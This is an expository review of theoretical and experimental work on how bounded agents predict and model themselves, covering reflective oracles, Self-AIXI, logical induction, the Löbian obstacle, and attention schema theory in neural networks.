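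The experiment used the errors of the agent's own predictor instead of program length. The agent plans a series of actions and measures its predictor's errors on them, both with the predictor fixed as it is now and with it learning from each action as the series unfolds. The interactivity score is the sum of the fixed predictor's squared errors minus the sum of the learning predictor's. The agent therefore looks for actions that it can't predict yet but can learn to predict as it goes along. If the predictor stops learning, the two sums are equal and the score is zero.

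The agent in the experiment had no external world and observed only its own actions. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent planned ten steps ahead. A neural network with up to four layers computed each action from the previous one, while a linear predictor forecast a weighted sum of future actions. Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep linear networks, in which each layer only forms weighted sums of its inputs, with ReLU networks, whose layers also replace negative values with zero and so let the network represent a much wider range of functions.

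The linear networks sustained their interactivity, while the ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed. The linear networks' actions formed a slowly changing wave, which the predictor could follow as long as it kept learning. The ReLU networks' actions had no predictable structure. Interactivity in the linear networks rose slightly with width and a lot with depth.

This is weak evidence about capacity as the theorem defines it. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so the extra depth mainly changed how the networks learned. The linear predictor may also have suited the linear networks better. Lewandowski and colleagues add that ten planning steps through four layers make the training calculation effectively 40 layers deep, and that the resulting instability could partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. The experiment does show that an agent with complete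 control over what it observes can still fail to make its own behaviour predictable to itself.

### Can an agent know how far ahead it can predict?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that an agent can't in general determine how far ahead its own predictions will be accurate. The argument combines Gödel's incompleteness theorem with chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error ε and the agent can tolerate an error of δ, the forecast is useful for about

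T(ε) = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)),

where λ is the rate at which errors grow and C is a constant. Suppose errors double every second, C is 1, and a robot is predicting the path of a ball that bounces between pillars. If it knows the ball's position to within a millimetre and can tolerate an error of a metre, it can predict about ten seconds ahead. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would add only another ten seconds.

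This part is standard. Ganguly's new proposition is that no consistent reasoning system can compute the agent's true horizon for every deterministic chaotic environment. The true horizon is the longest time the agent's forecasts stay within the tolerance from every starting state. Ganguly calls the supporting argument a proof sketch, and its main steps are incomplete.

The first step compares finding the horizon with the halting problem. To make this a proof, Ganguly would have to show how to turn any program into a chaotic environment from whose horizon one could tell whether the program ever finishes, but the preprint does not do this. The formula for T(ε) also weakens the comparison. It implies that errors will pass the tolerance by a certain time, so an agent that knew λ and C could calculate an upper limit on its horizon.

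Another step uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent system able to express enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The theorem doesn't rule out the system proving that a particular forecast will stay within a certain error. Ganguly asserts that for at least one agent such a statement about forecast error must be true but unprovable, without identifying the agent or showing that one exists.

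The sketch also uses the shadowing lemma, which states that in certain chaotic systems, a calculated path with small errors stays close to some true path from a slightly different starting point. The calculated path may therefore be realistic without being the path the system will actually take, but the lemma doesn't show that the agent can't find out when the two paths diverge.

The proposition could still be true, since many general questions about what programs do are undecidable. But it would rule out only a method that works for every chaotic environment. A robot that works in one building can compare its past forecasts with what happened, and might learn that it can predict the queue for the lift ten minutes ahead but not an hour ahead.

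## Consistent beliefs about one's own future choices

The contradictions that make self-prediction impossible arise when a forecast must name a single outcome or be right every time. For example, a robot that always turns the opposite way to its own forecast will be wrong whether it predicts "left" or "right". If it instead forecasts the probability that it will turn left, some value may still be correct after it reacts to the forecast.

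### Forecasts that stay correct

Two papers from 1954 give conditions under which such a forecast exists. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether an economist can publish a correct price forecast when buyers and sellers will read it. Simon asked the same question about election polls in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within a fixed range and varies continuously with the announcement.

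Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share x of the vote, and the candidate then gets a share f(x). Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, the difference f(x) − x is at least zero when x = 0 and at most zero when x = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some x from 0 to 1, and announcing that x gives a correct forecast. For example, if some voters desert whoever is ahead, f(x) might be 0.75 − 0.3x. A pollster who announced 60 per cent would see a result of 57 per cent, but an announcement of 57.7 per cent would be correct.

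Now let x be a robot's announced chance of turning left. If its actual chance is 1 − x, the only correct announcement is ½, which is not very informative because a robot that knew nothing about itself could have announced the same. If the announcement has less effect, so that the actual chance is 0.95 − 0.1x, the correct announcement is about 86 per cent, which is more informative.

A robot that always turned left when x was below ½, and always turned right otherwise, would have no correct forecast, because its chance of turning left would jump from 1 to 0 without ever equalling x. If the steering program instead reads x with a small random error, equally likely to be in either direction, the chance of turning left falls steeply but continuously as x rises, and ½ is correct again.

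An agent that knows how it will respond to each forecast of its own choice can find a fixed point, meaning a forecast that its response makes correct, by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. Ten halvings narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. But there may be more than one fixed point. If a robot turns left with exactly the probability it has announced, every forecast is correct, so something else has to determine which one it announces.

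### Reflective oracles

An agent that simulates itself to discover its response gets into an endless loop, because the simulated agent also simulates itself. The same happens when two agents each run the other's program to see what it will do. Game theory avoids the loop with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move a third of the time. *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this works by giving the players knowledge of how the others will play. The equilibrium doesn't describe players who have to learn this.

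Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, allow for learning. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general, such as whether a given program will ever finish. An oracle can normally answer such questions only about programs weaker than those that consult it. A reflective oracle also answers questions about the programs that consult it.

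Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define the questions and answers precisely. A question names a program, its input, one possible output and a probability p, and asks whether the program produces that output with a probability above p. For each program and input, the oracle has a number q for every possible output. These numbers add up to 1, and each is at least as large as the program's actual probability of producing that output. The oracle then answers as follows:

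- If p is below q, it always answers "yes".
- If p is above q, it always answers "no".
- If p equals q, it may answer at random, with whatever probability of "yes" is needed for consistency.

An agent can therefore approximate q as closely as it likes by asking first about ½, then about ¼ or ¾, and so on. It never has to run the program, so there is no loop even if the program is its own.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own output is more than 50 per cent likely to be "left". It outputs "right" if the answer is "yes" and "left" if the answer is "no". Let r be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so that the program outputs "left" with probability 1 − r. If r were below ½, "left" would be more likely than not, and the oracle would always have to answer "yes", making r equal to 1. If r were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer "no", making r equal to 0. Only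 r = ½ is consistent, so the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin and the program outputs "left" half the time.

The halting paradox needs a different treatment because the program may never output anything. Suppose the program runs forever if the oracle answers "yes" to the same question, and outputs "left" if it answers "no". The oracle can set q to 0.8 for "left" and 0.2 for "right", and always answer "yes". The program then runs forever, so its actual probability of outputting "left" is zero. This is allowed because q only has to be at least as large as the actual probability. When a program might not finish, the oracle can divide the missing probability among the outputs in any way. As a result, nobody can use the oracle to find out whether a program finishes, since q may be 0.8 for an output of a program that never outputs anything.

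Wyeth and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies the idea behind the 1954 results to infinitely many quantities at once, to prove that such oracles exist. They start with a complete set of proposed answers, work out how every program would behave if it received them, and then work out which answers would be right given that behaviour. A reflective oracle is a set of answers that this procedure can return unchanged.

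No computer can run a reflective oracle, but some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce provisional answers that converge on the oracle's. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed this in 2016 for programs with two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to any finite number of outputs. They use such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of agents uncertain which strategy in the set the others are using. Agents with such beliefs can therefore learn to predict one another, even though each is reasoning about the others' reasoning.

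A 2001 result by Foster and Young seems to rule this out. In matching pennies, a rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. Tiny random changes to the payoffs will almost always break this equality, so rational players will stop choosing at random. They will then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory doesn't allow arbitrary changes of this kind, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs to make the two payoffs exactly equal. This removes the contradiction, but their result then depends on extremely fine adjustments that a bounded agent could not reproduce.

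The theory also assumes that all players consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. The assumption is more reasonable when an agent predicts only itself, since it can use one oracle for all of its beliefs.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans its future choices instead of predicting them. It considers every sequence of actions and observations up to the end of its life. With four possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are about 100 million sequences five steps long.

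Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI that replaces this search with a self-model. It holds one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. It gives more weight to hypotheses that have predicted its experience well. At each step it chooses

the action a with the highest Q(h, a),

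where h is its history so far and Q(h, a) is the total reward it expects if it takes action a now and afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts. It makes a deliberate choice only about the present step.

The agent chooses an action that it estimates to be at least as good as what its self-model predicted. It then adds this action to its history and updates its self-model, so the next estimate of Q is based on a slightly better future self. Over many steps, these small improvements can substitute for a long search.

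Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two conditions. Self-AIXI's hypotheses about its own policy must include the policy it actually follows. It must also be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its shortfall from the best possible reward would not be much larger after actions it doesn't take than after actions it does. They conjectured that this second condition holds in all but a few exotic cases.

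They gave no example of a set of policies that meets the first condition. Such a set is hard to find because Self-AIXI's policy depends on its hypotheses, so adding its policy to the set can change the policy. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set, which gives Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about its own policy.

The second condition is harder to defend. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that it comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. The agent swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model assigns only a 40 per cent chance to choosing to swim, jumping in has an expected value of 0.4, so the agent stays. It would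 certainly swim once in the water, because swimming is worth more than sinking, but it never jumps in and so never finds this out. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim, and would do both.

Random exploration can break this deadlock. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) modify Self-AIXI so that it takes a random action in a small fraction of steps. The modified agent sometimes jumps in by chance, chooses to swim, and learns that it swims after jumping in. They prove that this agent eventually acts almost as well as possible without the second condition, provided that its hypotheses include its true environment and its own policy. How close it gets to the best possible reward depends on how often it explores.

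The guarantee is awkward because the agent also explores in the water. If it takes a random action in 1 per cent of steps, and its only options are swimming and sinking, it will sink in one of every 200 choices on average. The guarantee compares the agent with what is still possible after everything that has happened. A drowned agent can do nothing, so it counts as acting perfectly from then on.

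Kim and Lee also describe an agent with a much coarser self-model. For each available action, it predicts only the total reward it will receive over a fixed number of steps, not its own actions or observations. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose rewards matter 10 per cent less with each step of delay, and we want the agent to end up within 0.1 of the best possible value on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and Lee's theorem then requires the agent to predict its reward over at least 66 steps, distinguish at least 1,000 levels of reward, and explore on at most one step in 1,000.

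Even this agent faces self-reference, since its future reward depends on how it will act on its future predictions. Its hypotheses must include the correct probabilities of its rewards, given that it uses those same hypotheses to choose. The coarse self-model also has a drawback. Suppose a clumsy operator has steered a robot for months and dropped every parcel on the ramp. The robot may learn that taking the ramp leads to broken parcels, although it could climb the ramp safely by itself. An agent with a separate model of the building could use the same record to plan a better climb.

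An agent is sometimes right to doubt that it will carry out its plans. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it assumes that it will carry out its plans. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. But the same uncertainty keeps the swimmer on its island, and Wyeth suspects that some trade-off between these two effects is unavoidable.

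### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about itself separately from its beliefs about its environment. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead have hypotheses about whole universes. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to both the agent's observations and its actions, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about the rest of the world.

Suppose two robots share a charging circuit, and each has to choose slow or fast charging without knowing the other's choice. If both charge slowly, each gains 3 points. If both charge fast, they overload the circuit and each gains only 1. If one charges fast and the other slowly, the fast one gains 4 and the slow one nothing. The first robot assigns a probability of 50 per cent to a universe in which both run the same program and choose alike, and 50 per cent to a universe in which the second robot chooses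 by tossing a coin. In both universes, the first robot considers its own two choices equally likely.

Whatever the robot chooses, the other robot will choose the same with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Slow charging is therefore worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 points on average, and fast charging is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75, so the robot charges slowly. If it then finds that the other robot charged fast, it can rule out the universe in which they choose alike. From then on, slow charging is worth 1.5 points on average and fast charging 2.5, so it switches to fast charging.

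This is evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. A causal theorist would object that the robot's choice does not affect the other robot, and that fast charging gains an extra point whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for embedded agents, but philosophers still disagree about it. An agent can have consistent beliefs about its own choices and still have to decide which theory to act on.

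The belief that other agents may be similar follows from the prior that Meulemans and colleagues use, which gives simpler universes a higher probability. A universe in which two robots run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run different programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this preference for simplicity always creates some mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment.

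If the true universe, including the agent, is among the hypotheses, the agents' behaviour approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then does the best it can given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. To show that a set of hypotheses can meet this condition, Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Reflective Universal Inductor exists. This is an alternative to a reflective oracle, and it can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same prediction method.

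Wyeth argues that when both use a reflective oracle, separate and joint beliefs differ less than they seem to. Each kind of belief gives every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other does. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world, and an agent with joint beliefs can learn that it might as well be outside it.

An agent that becomes very good at predicting itself faces another problem. To compare two actions, it has to estimate what would follow from each, including the one it is almost certain not to take. Wyeth notes that agents of this kind never assign zero probability to a finite history, so the calculation is always possible. But if the robot is 99.9999 per cent sure that it will charge slowly, its estimate of what would follow from fast charging depends on the unlikely hypotheses that predict that choice. Wyeth leaves open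 how such an agent would behave.

### Knowing one's own probabilities within a margin

The agents above know every consequence of their beliefs. MIRI explains why a Bayesian agent can't learn mathematics simply by updating on each new proof. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so none of the agent's initial hypotheses is correct, and its beliefs can swing back and forth indefinitely.

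The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues avoids this by treating probabilities as market prices, which it revises every day as it computes more. Because the inductor is a program, statements about its future prices are mathematical statements, so it can assign prices to them too. *Logical Induction* includes three kinds of result about these beliefs.

The first is about introspection. Suppose that the inductor's probability for some statement today is 0.62. If it has been running for long enough, it will be almost certain that this probability lies between 0.6 and 0.65. But it may not be almost certain that the probability lies between 0.62 and 0.65, because the true value is at the edge of that range. The inductor's possible error about its own probabilities shrinks over time, but it doesn't have to reach zero on any particular day.

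This margin makes the second result possible. If the inductor gave the sentence "today, my probability for this sentence is below 0.7" a probability of 0.65 and knew this exactly, it would know that the sentence was true and should give it a probability of 1. But then the sentence would be false. The table shows who would profit at different prices for a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true.

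| Inductor's probability | Is the sentence true? | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Yes | Buyers gain $0.50 |
| 0.65 | Yes | Buyers gain $0.35 |
| 0.70 | No | Sellers gain $0.70 |
| 0.90 | No | Sellers gain $0.90 |

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 0.7. A new version of the sentence appears every day, so a trader could make unlimited profits by buying daily if the price stayed noticeably below 0.7, or by selling daily if it stayed noticeably above. Very close to 0.7, a trader would have to switch abruptly from buying to selling to be sure of a profit. No trader can do this, because the theory requires trades to vary continuously with prices.

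The inductor therefore gives the sentence a probability of about 70 per cent. It gives about the same probability to the equivalent claim that the sentence's probability is below 0.7. These beliefs are compatible because they don't settle whether the exact figure is below 0.7. The algorithm finds each day's prices by searching for an approximate fixed point of the traders' demands, so it relies on continuity, as the pollster does.

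The third kind of result concerns the inductor's future beliefs. In the long run, its current probability for a statement is about equal to the probability it expects, on average, to give the statement later. For example, if it gives a 10 per cent probability to a particular digit of π being a 7, it expects a 10 per cent chance that calculating the digit will make it certain the digit is a 7, and a 90 per cent chance that it will become certain the digit is not. It also trusts its later judgement, even without knowing what it will have learned. If it supposes that next year it will give a statement a probability above 80 per cent, it gives the statement at least about 80 per cent on that supposition.

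MIRI connects this kind of trust to planning. Bayesian updating ensures that an agent's actions on Monday don't work against its actions on Tuesday, but an agent too small to do Bayesian updating has no such guarantee. Without some trust in its future judgement, it might waste effort preventing its later self from changing its plans.

### Trusting a more capable successor

Suppose a robot is considering whether to install a better route planner. If it could predict every route the new planner would choose, it wouldn't need the planner. So it has to judge the planner by its general properties, such as whether it chooses only safe routes. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call this *Vingean Reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about minds much smarter than his own. Similarly, a chess player can expect a stronger program to beat her without being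 able to predict its moves.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that act only when they have proved that an action is safe. Suppose the robot works like this, and the new planner would use the same proof system but search for proofs faster. To approve the planner in advance, the robot has to prove that whenever the planner proves an action safe, the action is safe.

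A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. It concerns any consistent system of proof that can express enough arithmetic. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P itself. Let P be "driving down the stairs is safe". The proof has four steps:

- By a method like the one behind self-printing programs, we can write a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P".
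- Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove both L and the fact that L is provable, and from these it can prove P.
- We assumed that the system proves "if P is provable, then P". It can therefore conclude that if L is provable, then P.
- But this is exactly what L means, so the system has proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

If the robot could prove that everything it can prove safe is safe, it could prove that every action is safe, including driving down the stairs. A consistent system can prove this principle only for actions it can already prove safe individually, and the new planner was meant to make those individual proofs unnecessary.

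The robot could choose a planner that uses a weaker proof system, which its own system can show to be reliable. But that planner could approve only a still weaker successor. A robot that started with a series of ten systems, each able to show only the next to be reliable, could make at most nine such replacements.

The logical inductor's trust in itself is easier to achieve because it is approximate and concerns probabilities, whereas a proof allows no margin of error. But the theorem is about the inductor's own later beliefs, so it doesn't show that a redesigned successor would reason or act well.

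### What a small agent can use

These constructions differ greatly in how much computation they need. Finding a fixed point for a single forecast takes only a few steps, but the agent must already know how it will respond to each forecast. A reflective oracle would need unlimited processing power. Its limit-computable version gives an agent provisional answers at any time, but the agent cannot tell how wrong they are. The exact forms of Self-AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agents cannot be run in practice either, since they weigh every hypothesis in an infinite set.

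A computer can run a logical inductor or search for proofs, but not in a practical amount of time. Wyeth says that the best current methods for assigning probabilities to unfinished computations are claimed to beat every polynomial-time method, but take exponential time themselves.

Catt and colleagues tested a computable approximation of Self-AIXI against one of AIXI. Both made predictions from patterns in recent history. The self-predicting agent did better in three of the five test environments and equally well in the other two. This is some evidence that a limited self-model can replace part of an agent's planning, but the researchers chose the form of the self-model rather than deriving it from the theory.

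None of the constructions specifies what a small agent should leave out of its self-model. Their main requirement is that the agent's hypotheses include a correct description of the agent. If a robot has 1,000 bits of state and only 100 to describe itself with, this requirement doesn't determine which 100 to keep. Rational metareasoning does provide a rule for choosing, based on how much each fact improves the agent's decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's forecasts of its own choices will stay correct once it acts on them. Wyeth has stopped expecting the theory of AIXI to solve such problems directly, because an agent with that much computing power never needs a calculator or a notepad, but still thinks that studying approximations of AIXI might help.

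A robot can use the general approach, without the guarantees, by recording how often it carries out its plans. Suppose it has checked its motor 90 per cent of the times it planned to, and uses this figure as its forecast. If relying on the forecast changes its behaviour only slightly, so that its actual rate is 0.95 − 0.1x when the forecast is x, the next rates will be 86 and then 86.4 per cent, and the forecast will soon settle. If its actual rate is 1 − x, the forecast will swing between 90 and 10 per cent indefinitely if the robot uses only its latest rate, but will settle near 50 per cent if it averages over its whole record.

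## Simplified models of one's own attention and thought

A delivery robot that records how often it carries out its plans has useful information about its route planner, but the record doesn't describe how the planner works. If a visitor asked how it works, the robot would have to answer from a record it keeps for another purpose. People may be in a similar position when they describe their own minds. According to attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposed in 2011, people's beliefs about their own awareness come from a rough model that the brain uses to control attention.

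### From attention to reports of awareness

In *The attention schema theory* (2015), Graziano and Webb argue from four premises:

- Attention is a competition among signals, which begins in the eye and continues at every later stage in the brain. A signal that wins becomes stronger and has more influence on decisions, movement and memory.
- The brain controls this competition better if it has a model of it, which they call the attention schema.
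- The model is simplified. It tracks what attention is on and what attention makes possible, but contains nothing about neurons or how signals suppress one another.
- People's beliefs and reports about their awareness come from this model.

Suppose a woman is looking at an apple. Her brain represents the apple, herself, and her attention to the apple. In its model of attention, she has somehow taken mental hold of the apple, can shift that hold to something else, and can act because of it. The model includes no mechanism that could do any of this. Graziano and Webb argue that she will therefore conclude that she has a non-physical inner possession of the apple, and will call it awareness.

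The first premise is a common view of attention, but psychologists disagree about how much the word covers. Bernhard Hommel and colleagues titled a 2019 paper *No one knows what attention is*. If attention is a collection of separate mechanisms, the brain might need several models of it or none.

Graziano and Webb base the second premise on an analogy with the body schema, the brain's model of the body's position and shape. People whose arm is numb and out of sight have trouble moving it accurately. Researchers also cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, but even a fixed response counts as a model under that theorem, so it can't show that the brain needs a model of attention. Experiments on people provide better evidence. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, review studies in which a stimulus attracted people's attention without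 their being aware of it. The participants could not deliberately keep their attention on the stimulus, suppress that attention, or shift it to one side. This fits the theory, but whatever kept the stimulus out of awareness may also have deprived the brain of other information it needed for control.

The third premise is hard to dispute, since a complete model of attention would take up resources that the brain needs for other things. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* likewise says that a model used for control does not need full detail. According to the review, the theory tries to explain the special character of experience by this lack of detail.

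*Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) illustrates the fourth premise with blood flow in the brain. People can't report its complex pattern by introspection because the brain doesn't turn it into information they can use. Graziano concludes that people can report awareness only if something in the brain represents it. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the representation is a model of attention, or that people's reports draw on nothing else. When people call awareness non-physical, they may also be repeating what their culture has taught them.

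### An agent that tracks its own attention

Wilterson and Graziano tested the second premise with an artificial agent that played a game of catch. A ball fell through a 10-by-10 pixel grid in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down, and the agent had to catch it with a paddle. Noise turned each pixel on or off at random, except within the agent's spotlight of attention, a 3-by-3 pixel square that it could move. A second grid, the attention schema, showed where the spotlight was but nothing about the ball.

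The agent gained half a point for each step the ball was in the spotlight and lost half a point for each step it wasn't, so a perfect tracking score over ten steps was 5. Wilterson and Graziano trained five copies of the agent, each on 150,000 games. With the schema, the copies averaged about 3.5, meaning they kept the ball in the spotlight for 8.5 steps out of ten. Performance fell sharply when the researchers switched the schema off after training. Copies trained without it from the start reached only about 0.4, or 5.4 steps out of ten.

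The agent could in principle have managed without the schema, because the spotlight was also visible in the main grid as a clear patch in the noise. The second grid mainly made this information easier to use. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one with more training, might have learned to find the patch without help. They also gave the agent the spotlight's exact position, so the experiment shows that information about one's own attention is useful, but not that a simplified model is enough.

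*Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this. In its version of the game, the agent could move a square on the second grid independently of the spotlight. The square started at the spotlight's position but did not have to stay there. The table compares the two experiments.

| Experiment | What the second grid showed | Average tracking score | Perfect score |
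|---|---|---|---|
| Wilterson and Graziano | Exact position of the spotlight | About 3.5 | 5 |
| Wilterson and Graziano | Nothing, from the start of training | About 0.4 | 5 |
| Piefke and colleagues | Square moved by the agent | 3.74 | 4 |
| Piefke and colleagues | Exact position of the spotlight | 3.73 | 4 |
| Piefke and colleagues | Square moved at random after training | 0.93 | 4 |
| Piefke and colleagues | Nothing, from the start of training | −0.39 | 4 |

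The agent learned to use its square to keep track of the spotlight, although the two were often in different places. Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to work out the spotlight's position, which they did correctly 60 per cent of the time from the main grid alone, 61 per cent from the square alone, and 81 per cent from both, so a partial hint was as useful to the agent as an exact copy of the spotlight's position.

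The square helped most when the noise was moderate. If noise turned on every pixel outside the spotlight, for example, the agent could easily see where the spotlight was. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, and they removed the memory of earlier frames that Wilterson and Graziano's agent had. They suggest that an agent with such a memory might need a schema less. The researchers chose the size of the square and how it could move, so the agent didn't invent its self-model entirely on its own.

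### Other agents' attention

The theory also predicts that an agent with an attention schema will be better at working out what other agents are attending to. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues tested this in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), using teams of agents that had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. They compared five ways of connecting an agent's attention with a network that could monitor it. In the version closest to the theory, this network learned to predict the output of attention and could switch parts of attention off. That version performed best, but Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

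*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) adapted this design to image recognition. Its networks used the kind of attention found in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Learned scores determine how much each part of the input influences the rest. One network, the sender, classified pictures while the researchers recorded its attention scores. Another, the receiver, had to learn to tell real recordings from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

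| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 81% correct | 71% correct |
| Sender without a schema | 55% correct | 53% correct |

The sender's schema made much more difference than the receiver's. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict its own attention also makes that attention more regular, and so easier for others to read. But the schema also set some of the sender's attention scores to zero, and the researchers recorded the scores afterwards. Scrambling may have been easier to detect in a pattern with many zeros. Separating these explanations would require a sender that sets scores to zero without learning to predict its own attention.

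In a second task, pairs of networks coloured a picture together and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. However, the schema didn't make networks better at classifying pictures. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) applies the idea of an attention schema to managing attention in transformers.

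### Networks that become simpler by predicting themselves

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, looked directly at whether self-prediction makes a network more regular. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs, or judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of the networks also had to predict the activations of their own inner units. These networks learned by minimising

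w_c × classification error + w_s × average of (â − a)²,

where a is the actual activation of a unit, â is the network's prediction of it, and the weights w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. Training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by changing the activation. For example, a unit that always has the same activation is very easy to predict.

Premakumar and colleagues trained each version ten times and measured complexity in two ways. One was the spread of the connection strengths in the final layer, where a narrower spread means more connections are close to zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which roughly measures how many parameters a network effectively uses. On all three tasks, both measures were lower in networks that predicted themselves. The second usually fell further as self-prediction received more weight.

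Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, but it rose a little for film reviews. Some of the smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task when self-prediction had too much weight. Premakumar and colleagues could only estimate the real log canonical threshold, and they chose the estimate's settings partly by inspecting graphs.

The self-models in this experiment were not coarse, because the final layer had one output for every activation it had to predict. In the digit networks, that layer also received those activations as input, so it could have predicted them by copying. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a small self-model represents a large system. But it raises the possibility that a simple self-model becomes more accurate partly because the agent becomes simpler, and not only because the model improves. Attention schema theory's third premise leaves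 out this possibility.

### Models that nobody notices

These experiments test whether self-models are useful, and none of the agents had to describe its own attention. To explain beliefs about awareness, the theory also needs to explain why people don't treat those beliefs as the output of a rough model.

In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that there are no selves, only self-models that their owners don't recognise as models. He calls a representation transparent if its owner can't recognise it as a representation, much as we look through a window without noticing the glass. Introspection gives us the content of our self-model but not the earlier processing that produced it, so we take ourselves to be in direct contact with a self. He allows that some representations are not transparent. A lucid dreamer, for example, knows that her own mind is producing the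 scene.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008) applies a similar idea to categories. He imagines sorting objects into "bleggs" and "rubes". Bleggs tend to be blue, egg-shaped and furry, to glow in the dark and to contain vanadium. Rubes tend to be red, cube-shaped and smooth, to contain palladium and not to glow. A neural network that connects each of these five features to every other needs ten connections, while one that connects each feature only to a central unit standing for "blegg or rube" needs five. With 50 features, the numbers would be 1,225 and 50.

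The central unit saves resources and is useful for guessing features that nobody has checked. But suppose we have checked every feature of an object and found that it is blue, furry and cube-shaped. There is nothing more to learn about the object, yet the central unit may still not have settled. Yudkowsky argues that a person built like this would feel there was still a question of whether the object is really a blegg. He thinks this is why people can keep arguing about whether Pluto is a planet even when they all agree about its size and orbit. The person doesn't experience the unit as part of her own machinery, so she looks for the answer in the object.

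*Intuitive Self-Models* (2024), a series of essays by Steven Byrnes, extends this approach to the whole mind. Byrnes argues that the brain learns models to predict its sensory input, and learns models of its own activity in the same way. Since the cortex can't think many separate thoughts at once, people learn to picture awareness as a kind of space that a thought can be in or out of. They also learn to picture an inner agent that causes thoughts and decisions. Byrnes thinks that the picture of a space corresponds fairly well to something the brain does, but that the picture of an inner agent is much less accurate.

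Byrnes also discusses trance, meditation and hearing voices as conditions in which people may model themselves differently. If he is right, scarce resources alone don't determine what a self-model contains, because people with similar brains can learn different self-models. A theory of why people find awareness mysterious would then have to explain why they learned the particular self-model they have.

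### Leaving detail out and getting it wrong

A self-model leaves out detail when it is compatible with many possible states of the agent, but it misdescribes the agent only when it rules out the actual state. For example, if a robot's battery is at 63 per cent, a self-model that represents the charge as between 50 and 75 per cent is imprecise but correct. It would be wrong if it represented the charge as between 25 and 50 per cent.

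The arguments from limited capacity show that a bounded agent's self-model must leave out detail, but not that it must misdescribe anything. Even a one-bit self-model can be correct every time. The body schema omits some things, such as bones and tendons, and can also be wrong. Many people who have lost an arm still feel that it is there. They usually know that the arm is missing, so a false self-model doesn't always lead to a false belief.

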